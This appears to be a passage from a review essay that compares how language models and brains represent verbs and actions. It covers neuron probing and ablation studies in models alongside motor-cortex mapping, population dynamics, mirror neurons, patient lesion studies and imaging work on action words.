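Saki Norouzi and colleagues say their results resemble those of lesion studies, in which brain damage can impair a patient's verbs more than their nouns, or the reverse, but the resemblance is weak. To reproduce that pattern in Llama, they would have to disable the verb neurons and the noun neurons separately and measure the effect of each on both classes. If disabling the verb neurons mainly damaged verbs and disabling the noun neurons mainly damaged nouns, the model would have separable parts for the two. If both damaged verbs more, verbs might just be easier to disrupt.

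*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of test to the distinction between rules that depend on how words group into phrases and rules that depend only on word position. The researchers disabled the top 1% of neurons for each type of rule in turn. Across the models, disabling the neurons for phrase-based rules reduced accuracy on those rules significantly more than disabling the other set. The effect wasn't selective in Llama-2 or the smallest Qwen-2 model, and it only sometimes appeared in Japanese.

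*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses an even narrower test, which separates two meanings of one word. It reports that disabling neurons selective for the financial meaning of "bank" made a model worse at predicting sentences about finance, but not sentences about rivers. Disabling neurons with no preference for either meaning had a negligible effect. Across ten words, disabling the selective neurons was 5 to 72 times more targeted than disabling the unselective ones. The method could be adapted to compare "kick" as a verb with "kick" as a noun, where the grammatical class changes but the action described stays roughly the same.

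### Older studies of neurons and word classes

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained probes on four networks from 2018 and 2019: ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo, BERT and XLNet. They ranked the neurons by their probe weights, then retrained the probes on only the top-ranked neurons, adding more until the accuracy came close to that of the whole network. With 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons, the probe labelled words by grammatical class with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% using all of them.

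Interjections and the particle "to" needed few neurons, while verbs and nouns needed many. Durrani and colleagues suggest that words with a fixed grammatical function, or no ambiguity, require less information from the context. "To" has only one form, whereas verbs have many and can often also be nouns. XLNet's neurons were more exclusive to particular word classes than BERT's, which tended to serve several.

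In XLNet and the transformer version of ELMo, the neurons most useful for identifying word class were mainly in the lower layers, whereas in the Llama study accuracy rose with depth. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Durrani and colleagues labelled words that the network had already read, while the Llama study concerns a word that the model has yet to write. A network can identify the class of a word it reads in its early layers and still need most of its layers to work out the class of the next one.

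Durrani and colleagues set neurons to zero only in the input to the probe, so they didn't test whether the network itself used them.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) made this objection to such studies in general. They also showed that a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how well it ranks neurons. In some cases, one type of probe did better with a random or deliberately bad ranking than another type did with its own best ranking.

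Researchers changed activations in M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT with 768 neurons per layer, to find out which neurons the network uses. Setting neurons to zero revealed little. In most cases, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. When they zeroed 600 or more, the network mostly produced meaningless punctuation.

Shifting the neurons worked much better. To change a verb from the present tense to the past, for example, they moved each chosen neuron $i$ towards its average value for past-tense words:

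$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,(q_i^{\text{past}} - q_i^{\text{present}})$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, $q_i$ is its average for each tense, and $\alpha_i$ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. This is steering with a difference of means, restricted to a few neurons. An intervention counted as a success only if the network produced the same word in a different tense, such as "made" for "makes". With 30 neurons in layer 12, this happened in 46% of predictions for English. The ranking that worked best used only the differences in averages, without a probe.

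Antverg and Belinkov's measure of success is stricter than the Llama study's because it requires the rest of the word's meaning to stay the same. They would count a change from "makes" to "prepared" as a failure. The Llama study counts any change of class as an effect, whether or not the new word makes sense.

### Verbs in attention heads and sparse features

More recent work has studied components other than neurons, but the evidence on verbs is slight. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) compares how strongly each attention head in Qwen3-4B attends to verbs and to other words. Five heads, all in layers 4 to 6 of 36, attended more to verbs. The word that received the most attention from these heads was the verb in 22 of 24 test items. Wind acknowledges that the sample is too small to be statistically robust. These heads pick out verbs that are already in the text, so they may have no role in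 producing one.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups sparse features that tend to be active together. For prompts about the past tense of "hide", the researchers found some groups for the word and others for forming the past tense. They disabled these groups separately and measured how much the model's output changed. This suggests that a model can represent a particular verb separately from a grammatical operation on it. The operation isn't specific to actions, since verbs that don't describe actions, such as "know", also have a past tense.

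### Action verbs and state verbs

There is little evidence about where a language model might separate action verbs from state verbs. Recent work on related distinctions mostly tests behaviour. *A Scalable Tool for Measuring Manner and Result Verbs* (2026) describes two models that classify verbs as expressing a manner of acting ("sponged"), a result ("cleaned") or a state. Both models correctly labelled "ran", "bought" and "loves" in one sentence, but one wrongly labelled "endanger" as a state verb. A model that can make these distinctions must represent them somehow, but its answers don't show where it does so.

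Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld studied action nominals, which are nouns that express actions. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 96 artificial languages, which expressed the same meanings with different grammars. They then tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to a correct sentence than to one with a single error. Accuracy was 99.4% for the form of a verb in a simple sentence and roughly 91% for the form of an action nominal. The models therefore learned that the same kind of event takes one form as a verb and another as a noun. The experiment doesn't show whether they use a shared representation of the event for both.

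Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, examined internal representations of a distinction among action verbs. If athletes were running, it follows that they ran, but if a carpenter was building a gazebo, it doesn't follow that the carpenter built one, because the work might have stopped halfway. Seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters often missed this difference. When the text said only that an action such as building was in progress, six of the seven inferred completion in at least 94% of cases. Even when the text added an interruption, such as a storm destroying the unfinished frame, the models inferred completion in 46% to 75% of cases. Larger models did better, and Qwen2.5-32B was right in 91% of the cases without an interruption.

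Ma and Miyao argue that models represent the difference between "was building" and "built" but don't use it when drawing conclusions. Their evidence is that the two phrases produce somewhat different activations, but they measured this in BERT, which wasn't one of the seven models they tested. The two phrases also contain different words, so their activations would differ even in a network that didn't represent whether an action was complete.

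To find a representation of actions in a language model, researchers could train a probe to separate action verbs from state verbs, then test it on nouns, where it should pick out "destruction" but not "table". If it did, they could steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether it became more likely to describe an action while keeping the same grammatical class. The same approach would work for verbs that describe actions of the hand, foot and mouth, such as "grasp", "kick" and "chew". The verbs would have to appear in similar contexts, because "kick" often occurs near "ball" and "chew" near "food", and a probe could separate them by topic alone.

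## Planned and performed movements in animal and human brains

The motor cortex contains a rough map of the body, and damage to one part of the map mainly impairs movement of the matching body part. But researchers who record brain activity find information about movements well outside the matching part of the map, and in mice they find it in most of the brain. How localised an action seems therefore depends a good deal on whether researchers study damage or recordings.

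Recording measures brain activity, directly through electrodes or indirectly with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. Like a probe, it shows that information is present. Stimulation passes a current into brain tissue to show what activity there can cause. Lesion studies examine what a person or animal can no longer do after brain damage, similar to ablation in a network.

### The body map

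In the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues began stimulating the precentral gyrus, a ridge of cortex that runs down each side of the brain, in patients who were awake during surgery. About half of the sites produced a movement, usually of the foot, hand or mouth. Sites for the leg lay near the top of the brain, those for the face low on the side, and those for the arm and hand in between. Neuroscientists call such a layout somatotopy. Penfield's drawing of it, the "homunculus", shows a distorted human figure stretched along the cortex. The drawing simplified the layout. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023) recount in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* that the sites for different body parts overlapped substantially, and that Penfield called the drawing an aid to memory.

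Lesions and recordings support the broad layout. Lesion studies produce a similar map, according to *Understanding entangled cerebral networks*. *A Narrative Review of Stroke of Cortical Hand Knob Area* reports that damage to the hand knob, a bulge in the precentral gyrus, can seriously impair the opposite hand and fingers. In *Neural Activity during Voluntary Movements in Each Body Representation*, Higo, Kunori and Murata (2016) used stimulation to map the primary motor cortex in macaques, the part of the motor cortex with the most direct connections to the spinal cord. They then recorded neurons there while the monkeys reached, grasped and pulled back. The neurons at each site were generally active when the matching body part moved.

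The map also depends on how long the current lasts. When Michael Graziano and his colleagues stimulated single sites in the motor cortex of macaques for half a second, the animals made coordinated movements of several body parts, such as bringing the hand to the mouth or taking up a defensive posture. These sites seem to correspond to useful actions. However, a current that lasts this long can spread to connected areas, so the site might only trigger an action that a wider circuit organises.

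### Regions between the foot, hand and mouth

Gordon and colleagues used fMRI to revise the map further. They scanned seven adults for hours each and looked for places whose activity rose and fell together while the person rested. The foot, hand and mouth areas were each linked mainly to the same area in the other hemisphere and to the neighbouring cortex for touch. Three regions between these areas were strongly linked to one another and to the cingulo-opercular network, a set of areas involved in starting and controlling goal-directed actions. The researchers found the same pattern in averaged data from several large studies.

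Two of the adults also performed 25 different movements in the scanner. The foot and hand areas responded selectively, while the regions in between responded at least a little to most movements. In a separate task, the same two people saw grey symbols indicating which hand or foot movements to prepare, and moved when the symbols turned green. The regions in between were more active during preparation than during movement, but the foot, hand and mouth areas weren't.

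A planning result from two people needs confirmation, and the preprint *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network* (Sadiq and Waugh, 2026) provides some. In the study, these regions responded 3.4 times as strongly to the cue as to the movement. Part of the response to the cue could come from reading it, though, so the ratio may overstate how much of the activity is planning.

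In the movement tests, most movements produced two peaks of activity within an area, one on each side of its centre. Penfield's figure implies that bending the elbow should activate only one spot on the gyrus, between those for the hand and the shoulder. The fingers are at the centre of the hand area, with the wrist, elbow and shoulder in rings around them. *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations* found a similar arrangement with electrodes on the surface of the brain in 11 surgical patients.

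Decades of stimulation missed the regions in between, perhaps partly because surgeons didn't usually write down the sites where nothing happened. Gordon and colleagues reanalysed a recent stimulation study that had recorded these sites, and found that one area never produced a movement in anyone and matched the middle of their three regions. Direct recordings also support an interrupted map. *A motor association area in the depths of the central sulcus* describes an area, recorded with electrodes implanted deep in the brain, that is active during movements of different body parts on both sides of the body.

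The map can also form in unusual places. Gordon and colleagues describe a person who moved normally even though strokes around birth had destroyed the top third of their primary motor cortex. The surviving hand area was much smaller and lower than usual, with in-between regions above and below it. So a lesion doesn't always remove the function usually found at that site, at least if it happens early enough.

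### The whole body in the hand area

Recordings from small groups of neurons show much more mixing of body parts than fMRI does. Willett, Deo and colleagues (2020), in *Hand Knob Area of Premotor Cortex Represents the Whole Body*, recorded from the hand knob in people with paralysed arms and legs who had electrodes implanted to control a computer. The activity carried strong information about movements of the face, head, arms and legs. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* reports that neurons in this area are also active during speech.

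The patterns for the four limbs were related. Willett and colleagues describe a partly compositional code, with one component for the limb and another for the movement. In an idealised form, the population's activity would be

$$a(\text{limb}, \text{movement}) \approx v_{\text{limb}} + v_{\text{movement}}$$

where each $v$ is a pattern across all the neurons. The patterns for closing the hand and curling the toes would then differ only in the limb component. The researchers suggest that such a code could help people transfer a skill from one limb to another.

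Deo, Okorokova and colleagues, in *A mosaic of whole-body representations on the human precentral gyrus* (2026), extended this to 20 electrode arrays in eight people. They found information about the whole body at every site they sampled, but the signals for each body part were still strongest roughly where the homunculus places that part. *Motor somatotopy impacts imagery strategy success in human intracortical brain–computer interfaces* reports that this matters in practice, because the signals a person can most easily use to control a device depend on where in the gyrus the electrodes are.

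These results don't show that the hand knob helps to move the legs. Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist interviewed in *Single-neuron recordings zoom into ‘blurry map’ of human motor cortex* (López Lloreda, 2026), points out that neural activity isn't necessarily relevant to behaviour just because a movement can be decoded from it. The lesion evidence suggests that the hand knob matters mostly for the hand. Information about the legs could be there for coordination, or because connected areas send it.

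The location of the electrodes also limits the challenge to Penfield's map. They sit on the crown of the gyrus, which Deo and Makin both consider premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements. Much of the primary motor cortex lies in the groove behind it, where these arrays don't reach. All eight participants were paralysed, and López Lloreda reports that it is unclear whether the findings apply to other people.

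### A reach as a path through neural activity

Even within the arm area, single neurons are hard to label. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) recorded 469 neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys that had to wait for a signal before reaching for a target. Most neurons were active during both the wait and the reach, and their firing rates often rose and fell more than once. A neuron that fired most for one reach during preparation often fired most for another during movement, and the correlation between the two preferences was close to zero on average.

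The traditional explanation is that each neuron's firing rate $r_n$ depends on properties of the movement, such as its direction and speed:

$$r_n(t) = f_n(\text{direction}, \text{speed}, \dots)$$

Churchland and colleagues proposed that the activity of the whole population, $r$, mainly determines how that activity changes next:

$$\dot{r}(t) = f(r(t)) + u(t)$$

Here $\dot{r}$ is the rate of change and $u$ is input from elsewhere. On this view, preparing a reach puts the population in a particular starting state, and the movement develops from that state. A single neuron's apparent tuning to direction or speed may be only a by-product.

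To test the idea, the researchers reduced the activity of all the neurons to its six strongest patterns and looked for planes in which the state rotates. In two dimensions, a rotation at speed $\omega$ follows

$$\dot{x}_1 = -\omega x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \omega x_1$$

Suppose preparation for reach A puts the population state at (1, 0) and preparation for reach B puts it at (0, 1). After half a turn, the states are (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A neuron whose activity follows $x_1$ is more active for A during preparation (1 against 0), but more active for B after half a turn (0 against −1). The neuron's preference reverses even though the population state rotates in the same way for both reaches.

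The recorded activity rotated in the same direction for every reach, including reaches in opposite directions. The rotation lasted about one to one and a half cycles. One plane captured 28% of the variance on average, and two or three planes together captured 50% to 70%. Simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity showed no consistent rotation, and neither did the recorded activity of the muscles. But a model with two rotations could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. Rotations could therefore drive a reach, but the experiment involved no stimulation or lesions, so it cannot establish that they do.

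The rotation has other possible explanations. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that rotations also appeared in the somatosensory cortex when monkeys corrected their posture after a push. The brain might therefore produce the pattern by continually using feedback from the limb, rather than through activity in the motor cortex alone. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes the rotation to waves of activity that pass across the cortex. If neurons become active in the same order on every reach, their combined activity can trace a loop without any rule governing the population as a whole.

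Whichever explanation is right, preparation and movement use many of the same neurons, so a researcher can't find the planned reach by looking for a separate set of planning cells. The plan is more like a pattern of activity across the population, similar to a direction in a neural network's activations. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* (Lara, Cunningham and Churchland, 2018) reported that two areas can differ in their population patterns even when their single neurons show similar kinds of activity.

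### Action signals across the mouse brain

Steinmetz, Zatka-Haas and colleagues recorded about 30,000 neurons in 42 brain regions while mice turned a wheel to report what they saw (*Distributed coding of choice, action, and engagement across the mouse brain*, 2019). Neurons in nearly all regions responded when a mouse started to act, whichever action it was. The researchers found few neurons that distinguished the upcoming choice, and only in parts of the cortex, basal ganglia and midbrain.

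The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups in Europe and the United States, extended the search to 279 regions. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report its recordings from 139 mice. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The probes picked up 621,733 units, many of which mix the signals of several neurons, and 75,708 of them passed the tests for being a single neuron. The main analyses covered 201 regions with enough good recordings.

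| What the activity relates to | When the researchers measured it | How widespread it was |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the image | First 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons |
| Choice of left or right | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons |
| Speed of the wheel | From 200 ms before the movement began to 1 second after | Decodable in 163 of 201 regions |
| Reward or error | First 200 ms after feedback | Decodable in nearly all regions |

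The percentages of neurons and the counts of regions aren't directly comparable. A few neurons can be enough to decode a variable from a region, and the decoding didn't separate variables that occur together. The test for single neurons was stricter because it compared trials that differed in only one variable.

Choice signals were more widespread than in the earlier study. Some of the strongest were in the hindbrain, and parts of the cerebellum also had them. The researchers measured these signals before the wheel moved, so the signals can't be sensations caused by the movement. According to Meshulam and colleagues, the data rule out the idea that only a few brain systems are involved in a choice. However, the data don't show what each system contributes.

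The signals for the movement itself are harder to interpret because their sources could include muscle commands, copies of those commands sent to other brain areas, sensations from the paws, and general arousal. A mouse that turns a wheel may also move its face and body, and in most regions more than half of the neurons were correlated with at least one movement visible on video.

Other recordings confirm that these signals are widespread. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* found signals for licking throughout the 51 mouse brain regions it covered. *Behavioral decomposition reveals rich encoding structure employed across neocortex in rats* reports that 58% of neurons in the motor cortex encoded natural actions, as did 51% in the visual cortex and 55% in the auditory cortex. The rats were in the dark, so they couldn't see their own movements.

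All of this evidence comes from recording. Meshulam and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, silencing regions that seemed to be involved in a decision sometimes had little effect on behaviour. Either those regions aren't necessary, or others can take over, as backup heads do in language models.

### Separating the goal from the movement

In 2005, Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues recorded from the inferior parietal lobule, an area behind the motor cortex, while macaques grasped pieces of food either to eat them or to put them in a container. The researchers kept the movement similar, but many neurons that were active during the grasp responded much more strongly for one goal than for the other.

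Maria Alessandra Umiltà and colleagues did the reverse in 2008, changing the movement and keeping the goal. Their monkeys learned to pick up food with ordinary pliers, which close when the hand closes, and with reversed pliers, which close when the hand opens. Neurons in area F5 of the premotor cortex that were active when the monkey grasped with its hand were also active when it grasped with either tool. Their activity followed the grasp rather than the finger movements. Some neurons in the primary motor cortex behaved the same way, so the two areas don't divide neatly into one for goals and one for movements.

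Other work also finds information about goals in the primary motor cortex. *The Cognitive Side of M1* (Tomasino and Gremese, 2016) cites recordings in which the area's activity reflects spatial goals as well as muscle force, and adds that the area can be active when people read action words. Like the action expert in a robot policy, a brain area can contain information about the goal of a movement while mainly helping to produce it.

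In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the cortex of seven patients during brain surgery. When they stimulated parietal sites, patients felt a strong desire to move, and with more current they believed they had moved, although their muscles were still. When they stimulated premotor sites, patients moved but denied it. The intention to move and the movement can therefore occur separately. However, an urge to move the arm isn't a goal such as reaching for a cup. Gordon and colleagues also note that stimulating the motor cortex has produced both kinds of report.

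Lesions can also affect the planning and performance of movements separately. Damage to areas linked with the in-between regions can leave people able to move but inclined to rarely start a movement themselves. Gordon and colleagues cite a similar contrast in macaques. Lesions at the front of the motor cortex can disrupt movements the animal initiates while sparing those guided by sight, whereas lesions further back impair execution but leave intention intact.

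### Mirror neurons

*Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* describes F5 as an area involved in goal-directed hand actions. Some neurons in F5 are active both when a macaque performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma discovered these mirror neurons in the early 1990s. In 1996 the group reported that 92 of the 532 F5 neurons it recorded were mirror neurons. Many of them responded to one kind of action, such as grasping, but not to the sight of the object alone.

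Rizzolatti and his colleagues proposed that mirror neurons help an observer understand actions. When a monkey sees a hand grasp a nut, some of the neurons it uses for its own grasps become active, and they argued that this activity lets the monkey recognise what the other individual is doing. Fogassi's parietal recordings seem consistent with this, because some mirror neurons there responded differently depending on whether the experimenter was going to eat the food or put it away.

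Critics accept the recordings but dispute what the neurons do. Gregory Hickok argued in 2009 that nobody had shown that monkeys need mirror neurons to understand actions. He also argued that some people with brain damage can recognise actions they can no longer perform. Cecilia Heyes has proposed that mirror neurons result from ordinary learning. A monkey usually sees its own hand when it grasps something, so neurons that control grasping could become linked to the sight of a grasp, whether or not this helps the monkey understand actions.

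Learning could produce mirror neurons that later become useful, so Heyes's account doesn't exclude a role in understanding. The patients are a more direct challenge, because they suggest that people can recognise at least some actions without being able to perform them. Across groups of patients, difficulties with performing and recognising actions tend to occur together, but a stroke often damages several areas at once, so this correlation is weak evidence that the same neurons serve both.

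## Action words in the human brain

Reading the word "kick" can activate parts of the brain that control kicking. But this activation depends on the task, and a region near the back of the left temporal lobe responds to action words more consistently than the motor cortex does. Researchers disagree about whether people need the motor system to understand such words. If people don't need it, motor activity during reading is like information that a probe can decode from a network but that the network doesn't use.

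### Patients who lose verbs or nouns

Brain damage can make verbs much harder for a person to use than nouns, or the reverse. In 1991, Alfonso Caramazza and Argye Hillis described two patients who had more trouble with verbs than with nouns, one only in speech and the other only in writing. The difference appeared even with words like "crack", which can be a noun or a verb. Each patient could still produce verbs in the other form, so the damage must have spared the verbs' meanings and affected a later step, in which the brain retrieves a word's spoken or written form.

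Two years later, Antonio Damasio and Daniel Tranel reported that two patients with damage to the left temporal lobe had trouble retrieving nouns but not verbs. A third patient, with damage to the left premotor cortex, had trouble with verbs but not nouns.

When some patients lose verbs but keep nouns and others lose nouns but keep verbs, neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation and usually conclude that the two abilities depend on at least partly different brain tissue. As in a language model, a loss of verbs alone might only mean that verbs are easier to disrupt, but that can't explain the patients who lose only nouns.

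A double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has a separate part for each ability. In 1995, David Plaut damaged an artificial network that had learned to link written words to their meanings. Depending on the damage, the network became worse at either concrete words or abstract ones, although its designers had given it no separate parts for the two.

Studies of this kind often ask patients to name pictures of actions and objects, so the words differ in meaning as well as grammar. Da Silva, Machado and colleagues (2014), in *Action/Verb processing*, describe three explanations for differences in how the brain handles verbs and nouns. The brain might store them separately, with verbs in frontal areas and nouns in temporal ones. It might treat them differently only when it has to fit them into a context such as a sentence. Or grammatical class might have no neural basis of its own, and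 the differences might arise because verbs tend to describe actions and nouns objects.

Some evidence supports a role for grammar. When researchers suppressed part of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation, people took longer to produce verbs than nouns. The same was true of meaningless invented verbs, as in "he wugs". Other evidence supports a role for meaning. Da Silva and colleagues describe scalp recordings in which electrical activity differed between action verbs and nouns for visible things about 120 to 220 milliseconds after the word appeared. It didn't differ between verbs and nouns that both referred to actions.

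### Words for the face, arm and leg

In 2004, Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller scanned 14 people with fMRI as they silently read words for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The three groups of words activated different parts of the left motor and premotor cortex, roughly following the order of the motor cortex's map of the body. Some of these areas were the same as, or next to, those active when the participants moved their tongue, fingers or feet. Because the participants only had to read the words, the result suggested that the motor cortex responds automatically to an action word's meaning.

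Other studies have reproduced only part of this pattern. In 2005, Marco Tettamanti and colleagues had people listen to sentences about mouth, hand and leg actions. They found matching activation in the premotor cortex but none in the primary motor cortex. Watson, Cardillo and colleagues (2013) point out in *Action Concepts in the Brain* that several studies of action words or pictures found no significant activity in either area.

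Studies of idioms have also given inconsistent results. The motor cortex should be active for "kick the bucket" if it responds to the word "kick" itself, but not if it responds to the meaning of the phrase. Watson and colleagues cite an experiment that found activation for "kick" alone and for "kick the ball", but not for the idiom. But in 2009, Véronique Boulenger and colleagues reported that idioms containing arm and leg words activated the matching motor regions.

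Even when action words activate motor areas, the location doesn't always match the body part. *Imagery or meaning* reports weak activation in the hand area of the left premotor cortex for words with a strong connection to action, although the participants who rated the words had considered actions of any body part. The researchers suggest that activity for face, arm and leg words overlaps in the hand area because it lies between the face and leg areas. Alternatively, the area may represent more than the hand, as the recordings from the hand knob suggest. Either way, activation in the hand area is weak evidence that each word activates the area for its own body part.

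Whether action words activate motor regions seems to depend on the task. *Task-Dependent Recruitment of Modality-Specific and Multimodal Regions during Conceptual Processing* compares words strongly associated with actions to words that aren't, in three tasks. When participants decided whether a string of letters was a word, or judged the sounds associated with a word, the action words didn't activate any motor region more than the other words did. When participants judged the actions associated with a word, the action words activated large areas of both hemispheres. Some of this activation, including in the premotor cortex, overlapped with areas that were active during movement in a separate scan, called a functional localiser.

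This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the motor system responds automatically whenever someone reads an action word. Motor activity could still have a role in meaning, because people can recognise a string of letters as a word without thinking much about what it means. However, a question about actions may also lead people to imagine moving, which activates motor areas even without words.

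### Pooling the imaging studies

Two meta-analyses appear to disagree about whether action words activate the motor cortex, but they ask different questions. Both use activation likelihood estimation (ALE), which tests whether separate experiments report activity in the same places. An experiment usually reports the coordinates of its peaks of activity. Because these are uncertain, the method replaces each peak with a small cloud of probability, and then combines the experiments at every point $v$ in the brain:

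$$\text{ALE}(v) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p_i(v)\bigr)$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability that one of experiment $i$'s peaks truly lies at $v$. A point has a high score if many experiments have peaks near it. The researchers then check whether the score is higher than it would be if the experiments' peaks were unrelated.

Watson and colleagues started with 749 studies and kept 29 experiments that used fMRI or PET, an older scanning method that tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. Participants saw action verbs, still pictures of actions, or objects whose use they had to think about. The researchers excluded videos, deliberate imagery and tasks that required movement, apart from pressing a button or speaking. They also excluded comparisons in which pressing the button or speaking could explain activity in the brain's motor areas.

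The largest area of agreement was in and around the left posterior middle temporal gyrus, a ridge towards the back of the temporal lobe. There was no significant agreement in the motor or premotor cortex. This was also true when the researchers kept only the 18 experiments whose tasks required participants to think about the words or pictures, and when they analysed action verbs and action pictures separately.

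The method could have missed real motor activity, because words for different body parts should activate different places. If 30 experiments each have a 0.001 probability of activity at the same point, the score there is about 0.030. If ten of them use leg words, ten arm words and ten face words, and each group activates its own place, the score at each place is only about 0.010. The significant clusters that Watson and colleagues found had peak scores of 0.014 to 0.027, so splitting the evidence three ways could easily hide an effect.

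Watson and colleagues also had to exclude studies that looked only at motor regions, because their method needs results from the whole brain. They acknowledge that those studies provide the strongest test. Their result therefore shows that motor activation isn't consistent enough to appear across a typical set of whole-brain studies, but it doesn't show that the activation is absent.

Tomasino and Gremese did find clusters in the primary motor cortex, on both sides of the brain. But they included only experiments that had reported activity there, and excluded 331 studies that hadn't. Their analysis therefore shows where in the primary motor cortex the activity occurs, but not how often language causes it. Their language category also covered more than action words, including experiments on metaphors and on memory for words.

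Tomasino and Gremese found that four kinds of task activated the same spot in the left hemisphere: language, imagining movements, working memory, and emotion and empathy. The spot is in the hand area, 4 to 7 millimetres from where three earlier studies had found activity during hand movements. They think people may imagine movements without meaning to during all of these tasks. The activity at this spot is not specific to action words, so it fails the selectivity test for a localised representation of them.

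### When the motor cortex becomes active

If motor activity helps people understand a word, it has to occur while they are working out what the word means. Functional MRI is too slow to test this. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is fast enough, because it activates a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse at a chosen moment. A pulse over the hand area makes a hand muscle twitch, and the size of the twitch shows how excitable the area is at that moment.

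Papeo, Vallesi and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing*, applied such pulses to the hand area on the left side of the brain while Italian speakers read verbs. The participants decided either whether the verb described an action or, in a separate task, whether it had three syllables, which doesn't require understanding it. Across three experiments, at least two of which had fewer than 15 participants, the pulse came 170, 350 or 500 milliseconds after the verb appeared. Earlier work suggested that people recognise a word and start to access its meaning within about 200 milliseconds, and work out more of the meaning within about 400. The table shows the average muscle response on a standardised scale.

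| Time of pulse | Meaning task, hand verbs | Meaning task, non-action verbs | Syllable task, hand verbs | Syllable task, non-action verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 ms | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 350 ms | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| 500 ms | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Hand verbs changed the response only at 500 milliseconds, increasing it in the meaning task and reducing it in the syllable task. Verbs for actions of other body parts had no such effect. Papeo and colleagues conclude that the primary motor cortex becomes involved after people have understood the verb, and that its involvement depends on the task.

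Pulses at 350 milliseconds also slowed answers about non-action verbs in the meaning task and about action verbs in the syllable task. The pulses had no significant effect on answers about action verbs in the meaning task, though they should have had one if the hand area helped people understand those verbs. The groups were small, so the experiments can't rule out a weak early effect, and they tested only the primary motor cortex, not the premotor cortex.

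Other studies have found earlier or more helpful effects. *Kinesthetic motor-imagery training improves performance on lexical-semantic access* describes an experiment in which pulses over the arm or leg area made people faster at recognising verbs for actions of the matching limb. In another experiment, repeated pulses that inhibited a motor area made people slower with the matching verbs. These results suggest that activity in the motor cortex can influence how people process action words, whereas muscle responses only show that the activity is there.

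Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field, has also shown a response to spoken action words within 200 milliseconds. The response came from the frontal and central cortex, but the method wasn't precise enough to separate the motor cortex from nearby areas. Sokoliuk, Calzolari and Cruse (2019) later recorded from electrodes on the scalp and found that responses to motor and non-motor verbs differed between 164 and 203 milliseconds (*Dissociable electrophysiological correlates of semantic access of motor and non-motor concepts*). But they found no evidence that the sensorimotor cortex had a specific role. The brain can therefore distinguish the two kinds of verb early without necessarily using the motor system.

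Reading a verb can also affect movement. Mirabella, Iaconelli and colleagues (2012), in *Processing of Hand-Related Verbs Specifically Affects the Planning and Execution*, showed people verbs on a touch screen and told them to reach for a target if the verb described a physical action, but to keep still if it was abstract. People started reaching later, and made more errors, after hand verbs such as "to sign" than after foot verbs such as "to run". The effect occurred when the target appeared 50 milliseconds after the verb, and it lasted until the delay was about 600 milliseconds. It disappeared when people had to respond to the verb's colour and could ignore its meaning.

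Mirabella and colleagues take this as evidence that people understand action words by simulating the action. But the 50 milliseconds is the delay before the target appeared, not when the verb affected the movement. Participants still had to read and classify the verb before they could move, so the interference could have happened several hundred milliseconds later. The experiment shows that hand verbs and hand movements compete for a shared process, but that process could come after understanding.

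### Motion, actions or verbs in the temporal lobe

The left posterior middle temporal gyrus is close to MT+, an area that responds to visual motion. It may therefore respond to action words because people understand "run" partly by drawing on what they have seen of running. Consistent with this, Watson and colleagues found that pictures of actions gave more consistent activity than verbs at the back of the region, including MT+, while verbs gave more consistent activity further forward. They suggest that the brain derives representations of actions from visual motion, and that these become more abstract further forward from MT+.

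Marina Bedny and colleagues tested the motion explanation in 2008 by comparing verbs that imply a lot of motion, such as "jump", with verbs that imply less, down to verbs for mental states. If the region represented visual motion, its activity should have increased with the amount of motion in the verb's meaning, but it didn't. Verbs did activate the region more than the names of animals, even though animals move. Bedny and colleagues later found that the region also responded strongly to verbs in people blind from birth. Since these people have never seen anyone run, the response can't depend on visual memories, although other senses could provide information about motion.

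These results suggest that the region responds to verbs as a class, or to events in general. But it also responds to pictures of actions, which have no grammatical class. Watson and colleagues found an area of about 1.3 cubic centimetres where the activity for pictures and for verbs overlapped. People might silently name the pictures, but a simpler explanation is that both words and pictures can activate the same representation of actions or events. Others have proposed that the region combines all kinds of information about meaning, and Watson and colleagues suggest that actions might require more of this combining than objects do.

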